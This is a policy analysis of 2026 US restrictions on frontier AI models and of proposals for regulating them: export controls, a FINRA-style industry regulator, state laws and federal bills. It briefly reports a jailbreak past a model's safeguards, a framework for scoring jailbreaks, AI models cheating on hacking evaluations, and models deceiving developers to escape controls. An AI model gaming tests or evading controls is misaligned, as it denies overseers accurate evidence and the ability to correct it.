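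The dispute over the warning is harder to settle. Anthropic clearly did not withdraw Fable when officials first asked. But the problem took about two weeks to fix, so asking the company to fix it within 90 minutes was close to asking it to withdraw the model.

Some critics think the order was retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the administration did not plan similar controls on other models. An official said this was because no other model reached Mythos's level. Two courts have since ruled on the Pentagon dispute, though neither ruling settles why Commerce acted in June. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human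 extinction*).

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had begun showing officials its next model before the Anthropic order. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the launch with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other by the president's science adviser, wanted OpenAI to begin with a small group of partners and asked it to do so. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

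On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies a preview of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol was the strongest. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, so holding Terra back probably did little for security. Terra was also half the price of GPT-5.5, so holding it back kept a cheaper tool from customers who might have wanted one, such as small banks.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which customers got access. Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The memo is probably the better guide, because Altman was explaining the arrangement to the people who had to carry it out.

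CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. By 7 July the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a source told Axios. A White House official rejected that description, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The public release followed on 9 July.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and it had no legal duty to agree. But Altman had just seen what happened when Anthropic turned down a request. According to The Information, he told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. This suggests he thought refusing would delay the release longer.

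OpenAI also objected to the process it was following. It said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

### Why export controls?

Export controls let the government act immediately against an unwilling company, which the June executive order did not. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

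Under a rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a user in Paris.

The legal difficulty is that Fable's users never receive the model, only its answers to requests they send to Anthropic's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In the letter, Commerce also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, even though the order covered all foreigners.

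The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, as Anthropic itself accuses Chinese companies of doing. Rozenshtein suggests it could also argue that answers are controlled technology if they help people build cyberweapons. He considers the legal framework plausible but doubts that remote use of a model is an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

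Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for the government, arguing that officials should stop a possible leak of dangerous capability first and debate the facts later. This makes sense for an emergency lasting a few days, but it is a weaker defence of the second and third weeks, when officials had Amazon's report and access to Anthropic's engineers.

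A statutory safety review would work quite differently. No federal law establishes one for AI models, so the right-hand column describes how such a review would normally work.

| | Export-control letter of 12 June | Statutory safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Question for officials | Who may receive this technology? | Is this model safe enough to release? |
| People it covers | Foreign nationals, wherever they are | All users |
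| Standard | None published for AI models | Set out in the law or in an agency's rules |
| Developer's chance to respond | Afterwards, by negotiating or suing | Before the decision, with a right of appeal |
| End of the restriction | When Commerce chooses | When the model meets the standard |

The first two rows matter most for banks. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while shutting out a Canadian repairing an American bank's software. Nationality is therefore a poor test for preventing cybercrime, though it is a reasonable one for keeping technology from a foreign army.

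### What the restrictions cost

The best-documented cost is the time people spent without the models.

| Model | People affected | Time without access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All users | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | The U.S. organisations approved on 26 June | 14 days |
| Mythos 5 | Other partners, including foreign ones | At least 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 preview partners | None |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone else | Up to 13 days |

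Counting the delay as 13 days assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. If OpenAI would have waited anyway, the government's request caused a shorter delay.

Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but they could still use its older models. The loss was therefore the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Remote Labor Index tests models on realistic freelance projects. Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent of them to a professional standard, about twice as many as Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety. The loss was large for anyone with a project that only Fable 5 could do, but most projects on the test were too hard for both models.

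Defenders probably lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that companies with Mythos were using it to find flaws and test their defences, and that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Nobody seems to have counted the flaws that stayed open as a result, so the size of this loss is unknown.

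The loss of Mythos 5 is also the hardest to justify. Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, but the trusted partners were supposed to have the capabilities that those safeguards blocked. The earlier dispute over foreign partners may explain why the order covered Mythos 5. If so, officials could have removed the partners they distrusted and let the others keep their access.

Legion, an American startup that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". That seems exaggerated, because competitors that used Fable had lost it too. Legion would have been worse off if Anthropic had cut off only foreigners, since rivals with all-American staff would have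 kept the model.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of depending on a few powerful AI tools and urged countries to "build out and diversify", according to Asianet Newsable. The EU had gained access to Mythos only earlier that month, after weeks of talks. If customers abroad now prefer suppliers whose models Washington cannot withhold, American developers could lose sales for years, though there is no good estimate of how much.

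Investors' losses are harder to find than their reactions because Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated Anthropic's value 90 days ahead. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it ended, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one company's forecasts, not market prices, but they suggest that the ban made a bad outcome worse without much changing the most likely one. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the following quarter, so any lasting damage to its sales was too small to be obvious.

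Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, advises businesses to require suppliers to show that they can switch to another model. A bank that follows this advice has to pay for testing and maintaining a second system even if no ban comes.

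### What the restrictions achieved

The clearest benefit is that Anthropic fixed the weakness by training a new classifier, which blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable's users have to put up with this long after the ban.

Whether taking Fable offline made people much safer depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. If much weaker models could do the same thing, an attacker could use one of them instead. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI's testers thought that about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to go offline while Anthropic improved them.

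The government also got promises from Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to tell it about malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic made more specific promises: to give officials early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government tests.

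These promises could matter more than the classifier, because they apply to future models that may be far more dangerous. But Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and some of its promises continue that work. The ban probably got the government more cooperation than it would otherwise have had, and got it sooner. It may also have made other developers more wary. One cyber lawyer asked Bloomberg Government why a company would volunteer for tests if it thought the results were wrong and could lead to a ban.

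A more general benefit came from the argument over how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks, using four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker can do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

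Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first question. It might score higher on the last, because Anthropic called the method relatively simple. Officials would still have to decide how much weight to give each answer, but they and the company would at least be arguing about the same questions.

CAISI had extra time to test GPT-5.6, but neither the government nor OpenAI seems to have named a flaw that the delay allowed them to find or fix. Testers may have found something that officials kept secret, or confirmed that the safeguards worked, which would also be useful. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the 13-day delay was worthwhile.

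### Restriction and the lack of rules

The OpenAI case suggests that a short restriction before release can cause fairly little disruption. Nobody lost a tool they already relied on, about 20 companies could start work at once, and the public waited less than two weeks. The Anthropic restriction lasted only six days longer but was much more disruptive, because the government acted after customers had begun to use the model and the order made no exception for defenders.

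Much of that extra disruption came from how the government acted. A published rule could have specified how serious a jailbreak must be before Anthropic has to withdraw a model, and how long the company has to fix the problem. It could also have let trusted partners keep using Mythos 5. Anthropic might have kept Fable online by sending every security-related request to an older model until the new classifier was ready, which would have spared most users. With 90 minutes and no written standard, there was little chance to work out such a compromise.

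R Street Institute goes further, calling the order the mandatory approval scheme that Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier, but with even less process. That fairly describes the order's effect on Anthropic, which could not offer the model to foreigners without permission. The terms for ending the ban added little process. Commerce kept the right to reimpose it "should circumstances change", and Lutnick's letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

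However, better rules would not have removed the trade-off. If GPT-5.6 had gone through a published review of the same length, customers would still have waited 13 days, although they would have known in advance how long the wait would be. The two cases also do not show that restrictions improve security, since there is no record of either restriction preventing an attack.

On the day of the ban, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The dispute led to a proposal for an industry-funded regulator.

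Any such process would need to allow for emergencies. If a jailbreak gave strangers a way into banks' payment systems, waiting for a hearing before acting would be reckless. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to show their evidence to an independent judge within, say, five days. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had a hearing by 17 June. Instead, its talks with the government reached an impasse on 16 June, and Fable stayed offline for another two weeks.

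## Would an industry-funded regulator work better?

After the June restrictions, which followed no written rules, support grew quickly for an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates U.S. stockbrokers. AI companies would fund the regulator and help write its rules, and a federal agency would supervise it. Such a body could probably test AI models better than the government does now, but giving it the final say over releases would be risky and perhaps unconstitutional.

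### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation that a firm must join before it can trade securities, and more than 3,000 firms have joined. Their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, according to Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Fines go into a separate account with limits on its use, according to FINRA (2026). This should reduce any temptation to fine firms just to pay the staff.

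FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Governors serve three-year terms, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*.

FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC can reject or rewrite them. On 22 January 2026, for example, FINRA asked to change its rules on underwriting terms and private placements, and five days later the SEC issued a *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026). A major change usually takes a few months, because the public can comment and the SEC has to approve it. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

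Members have to obey FINRA because it can inspect them, fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

### The AI versions

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed an industry-funded regulator for AI on 29 April, before the government had restricted any model. Congress would create a supervising agency and make every frontier developer join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which all the major developers except xAI already belonged. The forum could suspend a model that a company released in breach of the forum's rules.

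Google adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June and called the new body a "FARO", according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too, and wanted countries to eventually recognise each other's tests.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Developers would at first submit models to a testing body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the dangers became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls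 for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Three days later, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which would report to the SEC. The sources said the plan would let both Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set safety standards. This difference could be important because neither Thomas nor Hassabis reserves a seat for banks, which would bear much of the damage from a bad model release. But officials had not settled how to fund the regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet looked at it.

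The plan seems to have stalled. The administration internally circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body but got no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. At a House hearing on 15 September, members of both parties asked Bessent anxious questions about AI, according to Williams (2026) in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*. By then he was saying publicly that AI companies could stop whenever they wanted, according to Talk Radio 1190's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). Two weeks later the White House announced its pact with six companies, which relies on auditors that the companies hire themselves. There has been no public sign of the draft order since, so the regulator Hassabis wants will almost certainly not be created this year.

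### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted instead

The June proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic rely on government agencies. OpenAI's proposal, published on 2 June, would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but would not let it block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allowed. CAISI was poorly placed to take on more work, since its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI* (2026).

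Anthropic released its plan eight days after OpenAI's, with an essay by Dario Amodei. The plan is patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Under it, a federal agency could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the agency to have this power from the start. Amodei proposed more detailed legislation in November.

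| Plan | Who pays | Who tests | Is review mandatory? | Who can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, July version | Computing providers, through a levy | The industry body | Yes | The industry body, subject to appeal |
| Hassabis | Mostly AI companies | The industry body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not at first | Nobody at first, then the industry body |
| Bessent | Undecided | A new regulator | Apparently not | Unclear |
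| OpenAI | Congress funds CAISI, and developers hire annual auditors | CAISI | Yes | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Presumably Congress | Outside testers, under a federal agency | Yes | The federal agency |

Hassabis's plan starts weaker than OpenAI's, because a developer could skip the review, but it would end up much stronger once the review became compulsory. Nobody has said how reliable the tests would have to be before that happened, or who would decide. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar criticism. Bengio understood why review would be voluntary at first but wanted a precise roadmap for making it mandatory.

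### What industry money could buy

The best argument for industry funding is that good testers are expensive. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Paying 200 of them would cost about $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The industry could easily afford this, and an industry-funded regulator would not have to wait for Congress to pass a budget.

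An industry-funded regulator could also update its tests quickly, for example by replacing a hacking test within weeks of a new model getting full marks on it. Rules that need the supervisor's approval would take longer to change. If a major change took three months, as it might at FINRA, developers could release half a dozen models in the meantime.

Startups could plan a launch around published rules, which they cannot do with the unpublished August framework. Banks would also have a better idea of when a new model would arrive.

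Compulsory rules would also protect developers that test carefully from losing customers to those that don't. Thomas cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee for new models because it didn't want to be bound while competitors were "blazing ahead". Rivals that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, but Congress could exempt a supervised body, as it has in finance. However, if the whole industry delayed its models, customers couldn't switch to another developer to avoid the wait.

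These arguments persuaded some unlikely people. Kahn reports that even David Sacks thought the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

### Would the companies control it?

Critics can find much to fault in FINRA's record. A few years ago it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules.

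An industry-funded AI regulator would be easier to capture than FINRA because it would have far fewer members. If FINRA's members all paid the same, each would provide about 0.03 percent of its budget. If five AI developers funded a regulator equally, each would provide 20 percent, and a threat to stop paying would be hard to ignore.

The usual reply is that independent governors should outnumber those from the industry, as they do at FINRA. But on 2 November FINRA asked the SEC to approve a board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The public majority dates from 1996, when the SEC found that traders on the Nasdaq stock market had too much influence over FINRA's predecessor, which ran the market. FINRA argues that the conflict of interest disappeared when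 its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006. That may be true, but the request suggests that an AI regulator could also lose its public majority once people forgot why it was required.

Congress could prevent this by writing the majority into law. Thomas suggests other protections too:

- Developers would elect the industry governors together, so that no company had a guaranteed seat.
- A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones.
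- The levy on computing providers would make the body less dependent on any one developer.
- If the body failed to write a rule that the supervising agency asked for, the agency could write it instead.

Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. This rivalry should help when a rule hurts some companies more than others, but not when they all want the same thing, such as a shorter test or a narrow definition of a serious flaw. In those cases, a few seats for banks and software maintainers would probably be more useful, since a weak test would harm them and they would gain little from an early release. Small banks would need their own seat, because the largest ones may already have early access to the models.

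### The credit-rating precedent

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this arrangement the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

The parallel is weaker if every developer has to use a single regulator. A strict rating agency lost business because bond issuers that disliked its standards could hire another, but developers could not take their fees elsewhere. The comparison fits the September pact much better, because the pact lets each company choose its own auditor and replace one that is too demanding.

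Under the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral sources would fund the people who decide what counts as safe. Research institutions such as RAND would run the tests. This arrangement would make it harder for companies to buy lenient standards, but someone else would have to pay for standard-setting, the most important part of the work. If Congress paid, the standards would again depend on annual budgets.

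### Secret findings and weak tests

An AI test might reveal a new way to break into banks, which would be more useful to a hostile state than a FINRA finding that a broker had cheated customers. The body would also have access to unreleased models from every leading developer, making it a prime target for spies. According to Thomas, the SEC does not have the security clearances or technical staff to supervise such work.

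Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. The public would see a rating, the developer would get confidential findings about its model, and only people with clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities. They want to set these levels before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. For banks, the system would also need a way to quickly tell the people who maintain payment software about any flaw a test uncovered, whether or not they had clearance.

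The tests may not be good enough to support a binding decision. Benchmarks become too easy, and a developer can change a model after it passes. There is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers that OpenAI wants CAISI to track, such as a model escaping human control. Hacking is easier to measure, but even there AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations.

One remedy is to certify how a company tests and monitors its models, and to describe any single test result as provisional. Hassabis also wants the body to develop tests that AI companies cannot see in advance. Both ideas are sensible, but neither makes it safe to assume that a model that passes is harmless. A government regulator would have the same problem, so weak tests are a reason to be cautious about mandatory approval in general, but little reason to prefer one kind of regulator over the other.

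### Would it keep new companies out?

Khan compares the review to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated review, but a startup might have to hire them just as it was spending everything it had on its first frontier model.

Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of complying would not deter a serious competitor. Membership would start at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations used in training, a threshold that only a handful of models reach. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including most models from startups and universities.

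This reply is convincing as long as the threshold stays high and the established companies don't set it. Thomas would let the supervising agency set the threshold. Hassabis would let the new body choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, which gives its members more opportunity to set the threshold where it suits them.

A threshold that rises with the best models has the same flaw as the official definition of a frontier model. It would eventually exempt an open-weight model as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview was in April. The threshold for hacking ability should therefore depend on what a model can do to real systems, even if other thresholds rise with the best models.

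### How far the comparison with finance holds

FINRA's funding, specialist staff and ability to change technical rules without an act of Congress would transfer best to an AI regulator. Finance also provides a tested way to make competitors follow the same rules under a public supervisor.

The comparison is much weaker on enforcement. FINRA can bar a broker from the only legal route into the U.S. securities business. An AI regulator could keep a model off American cloud services, but like any U.S. release rule, this would not stop a criminal from downloading a foreign one. Thomas would bar U.S. companies from deploying open-weight models that a public registry had not cleared. Only honest companies would obey this rule, so it could take useful tools away from defenders. According to a headline in Kahn's newsletter, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight an automated cyberattack because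 the safeguards on American models got in the way.

A broker that cheats usually harms its own customers, who can complain to FINRA. But a hacked bank may never find out which AI model the hacker used, so an AI regulator would get fewer warnings from victims and would have to find more problems itself. Fines would also be less useful, because they come after the damage.

### Can a private body block a release?

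Under the private nondelegation doctrine, courts generally do not let Congress give private organisations power over other companies unless public officials stay in charge. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Losing the right to release a model could be as serious for a developer as expulsion is for a broker, so an AI body's decisions would probably need the same kind of review.

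Morgan (2026) raises a second objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, arguing that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal law without being appointed in the way the Constitution requires for government officers. The Washington Legal Foundation, where Morgan works, made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If courts accept it, government review might not be enough to make a similar AI regulator constitutional.

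The argument also conflicts with one of Thomas's main reasons for wanting such a body. Presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and Thomas hopes a private board would be safer from political pressure. But Morgan objects to FINRA because its officials use government power without being accountable to the president, and this objection becomes stronger the more independent the board is.

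Adding government control would reduce the legal risk but make the regulator slower. The Cato Institute points out that this happened in finance. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chair of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead and the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. An AI regulator might end up with many of the delays it was meant to avoid, and a three-stage appeal could outlast a model's useful life.

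Cato proposes splitting the work among private bodies that specialise in particular risks, with CISA supervising the one for cybersecurity. These bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, but a government agency would have to either make or promptly review any decision to block a release. Having several bodies could bring back some of the shopping around that weakened credit ratings, and CISA has lost many of its staff. A single testing body might be simpler, but separating testing from the power to block releases is a good idea.

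Joseph Hoefer, who wrote the *Washington Examiner* article, supports a similar division and would make any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) also accepts limited self-regulation, but only alongside public oversight.

The private body could test a model for up to 30 days and send its findings to the agency, which would then have perhaps five days to block or allow the release. The agency would still need a few experts of its own, because without them it would have to accept the industry testers' findings, and its power to block a release would have little effect.

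## What would Congress and the states require?

No federal agency has a general power to block a dangerous model, and only Congress can grant that power. For now, the binding American laws written specifically for frontier models are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted them, and all three focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws can force a developer to disclose a danger, but neither California's nor New York's lets officials stop a release.

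### What the state laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. These developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model when they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect their model weights from theft. They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only inside the company. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

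New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law, so a developer can largely use the same plan in both states.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
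|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Full duties apply to | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
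| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, so the fines alone are unlikely to deter a large developer. Bad publicity might, and so might a customer's lawyer who can show that the company broke its own published plan.

Both laws define a reportable incident narrowly. The definitions mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet caused harm, the developer might not have to report the theft, even though a warning would be most useful to banks at that point.

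Few published estimates exist of what these laws cost developers. If compliance took ten full-time staff at $400,000 each, plus $1 million in outside fees, it would cost $5 million a year. That would be 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic. The real cost could be several times higher but would still be small for the largest developers, most of which wrote safety plans before any law required them.

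### Should federal law override the states?

Three similar laws are not much of a burden. A developer that discovered an incident on 1 March 2027 might have to tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March, which mostly means sending the same report twice. Opponents of state laws worry more about the next ten laws. If each had its own definitions, tests and deadlines, the fixed costs would multiply. The strictest state could also set policy for the whole country, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. A bank in Ohio, for example, might have to wait for a model because of a law its own state did not pass.

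Supporters reply that the states are filling a gap left by Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Meanwhile, California has been working out how to check what developers tell it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

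The gap is a good reason to keep state laws until Congress acts, but a weaker reason to keep them afterwards. A better reason to keep them then is that a federal law might be weak or soon out of date. A coalition of advocacy groups made this argument in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and warned against giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

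Congress could also remove duplicate paperwork without overriding state law. SB 53 already lets California officials accept incident reports that a developer makes under an equivalent federal rule.

President Trump tried to settle the dispute without Congress in his December 2025 order, which created the task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and asked his advisers to draft a bill to override them. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order; a court has to strike it down or Congress has to preempt it.

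### The June bargain

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, the largest developers would have faced binding federal audits, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

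States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. Roll Call (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The sponsors wanted to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by replacing all three with one national version (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026).

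Licensed private organisations would have checked the largest developers' models and reported to the federal testing centre at least twice a year. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block any model that one of these organisations found too dangerous to release. The court would at least have given the developer a hearing, which Anthropic did not get in June.

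The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, labour and civil-society groups soon objected too (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have overridden state rules only on the catastrophic risks that the federal law covered, leaving states free to legislate on matters such as privacy and child safety. This won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report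 violations.

Senators were still considering the same trade in September. Their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, the leading bills no longer included this trade. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws, and neither do its two rivals. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

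### Three federal bills

The two rival proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

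| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger ones in the July version | The most advanced models | Frontier developers, including models they use only internally |
| Testing | Licensed independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Commerce can block a dangerous model | Nobody may release an advanced model without approval | Commerce can block a release, and can order an emergency halt |
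| Liability | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version | None reported | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against others, and face civil penalties |
| Start date | 180 days for Commerce to write most rules in the July version | Not reported | Emergency powers almost at once, most other duties after 18 months |
| Effect on state law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

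The three bills would burden releases very differently. Under the MONITOR Act, every advanced model, even a harmless one, would have to wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so most releases would go ahead on time unless somebody found a serious danger. The SAFE AI Act would burden releases to customers more than the FRONTIER Act but less than the MONITOR Act. It would be the most intrusive for developers, because government evaluators would test a model before the company could use it even internally.

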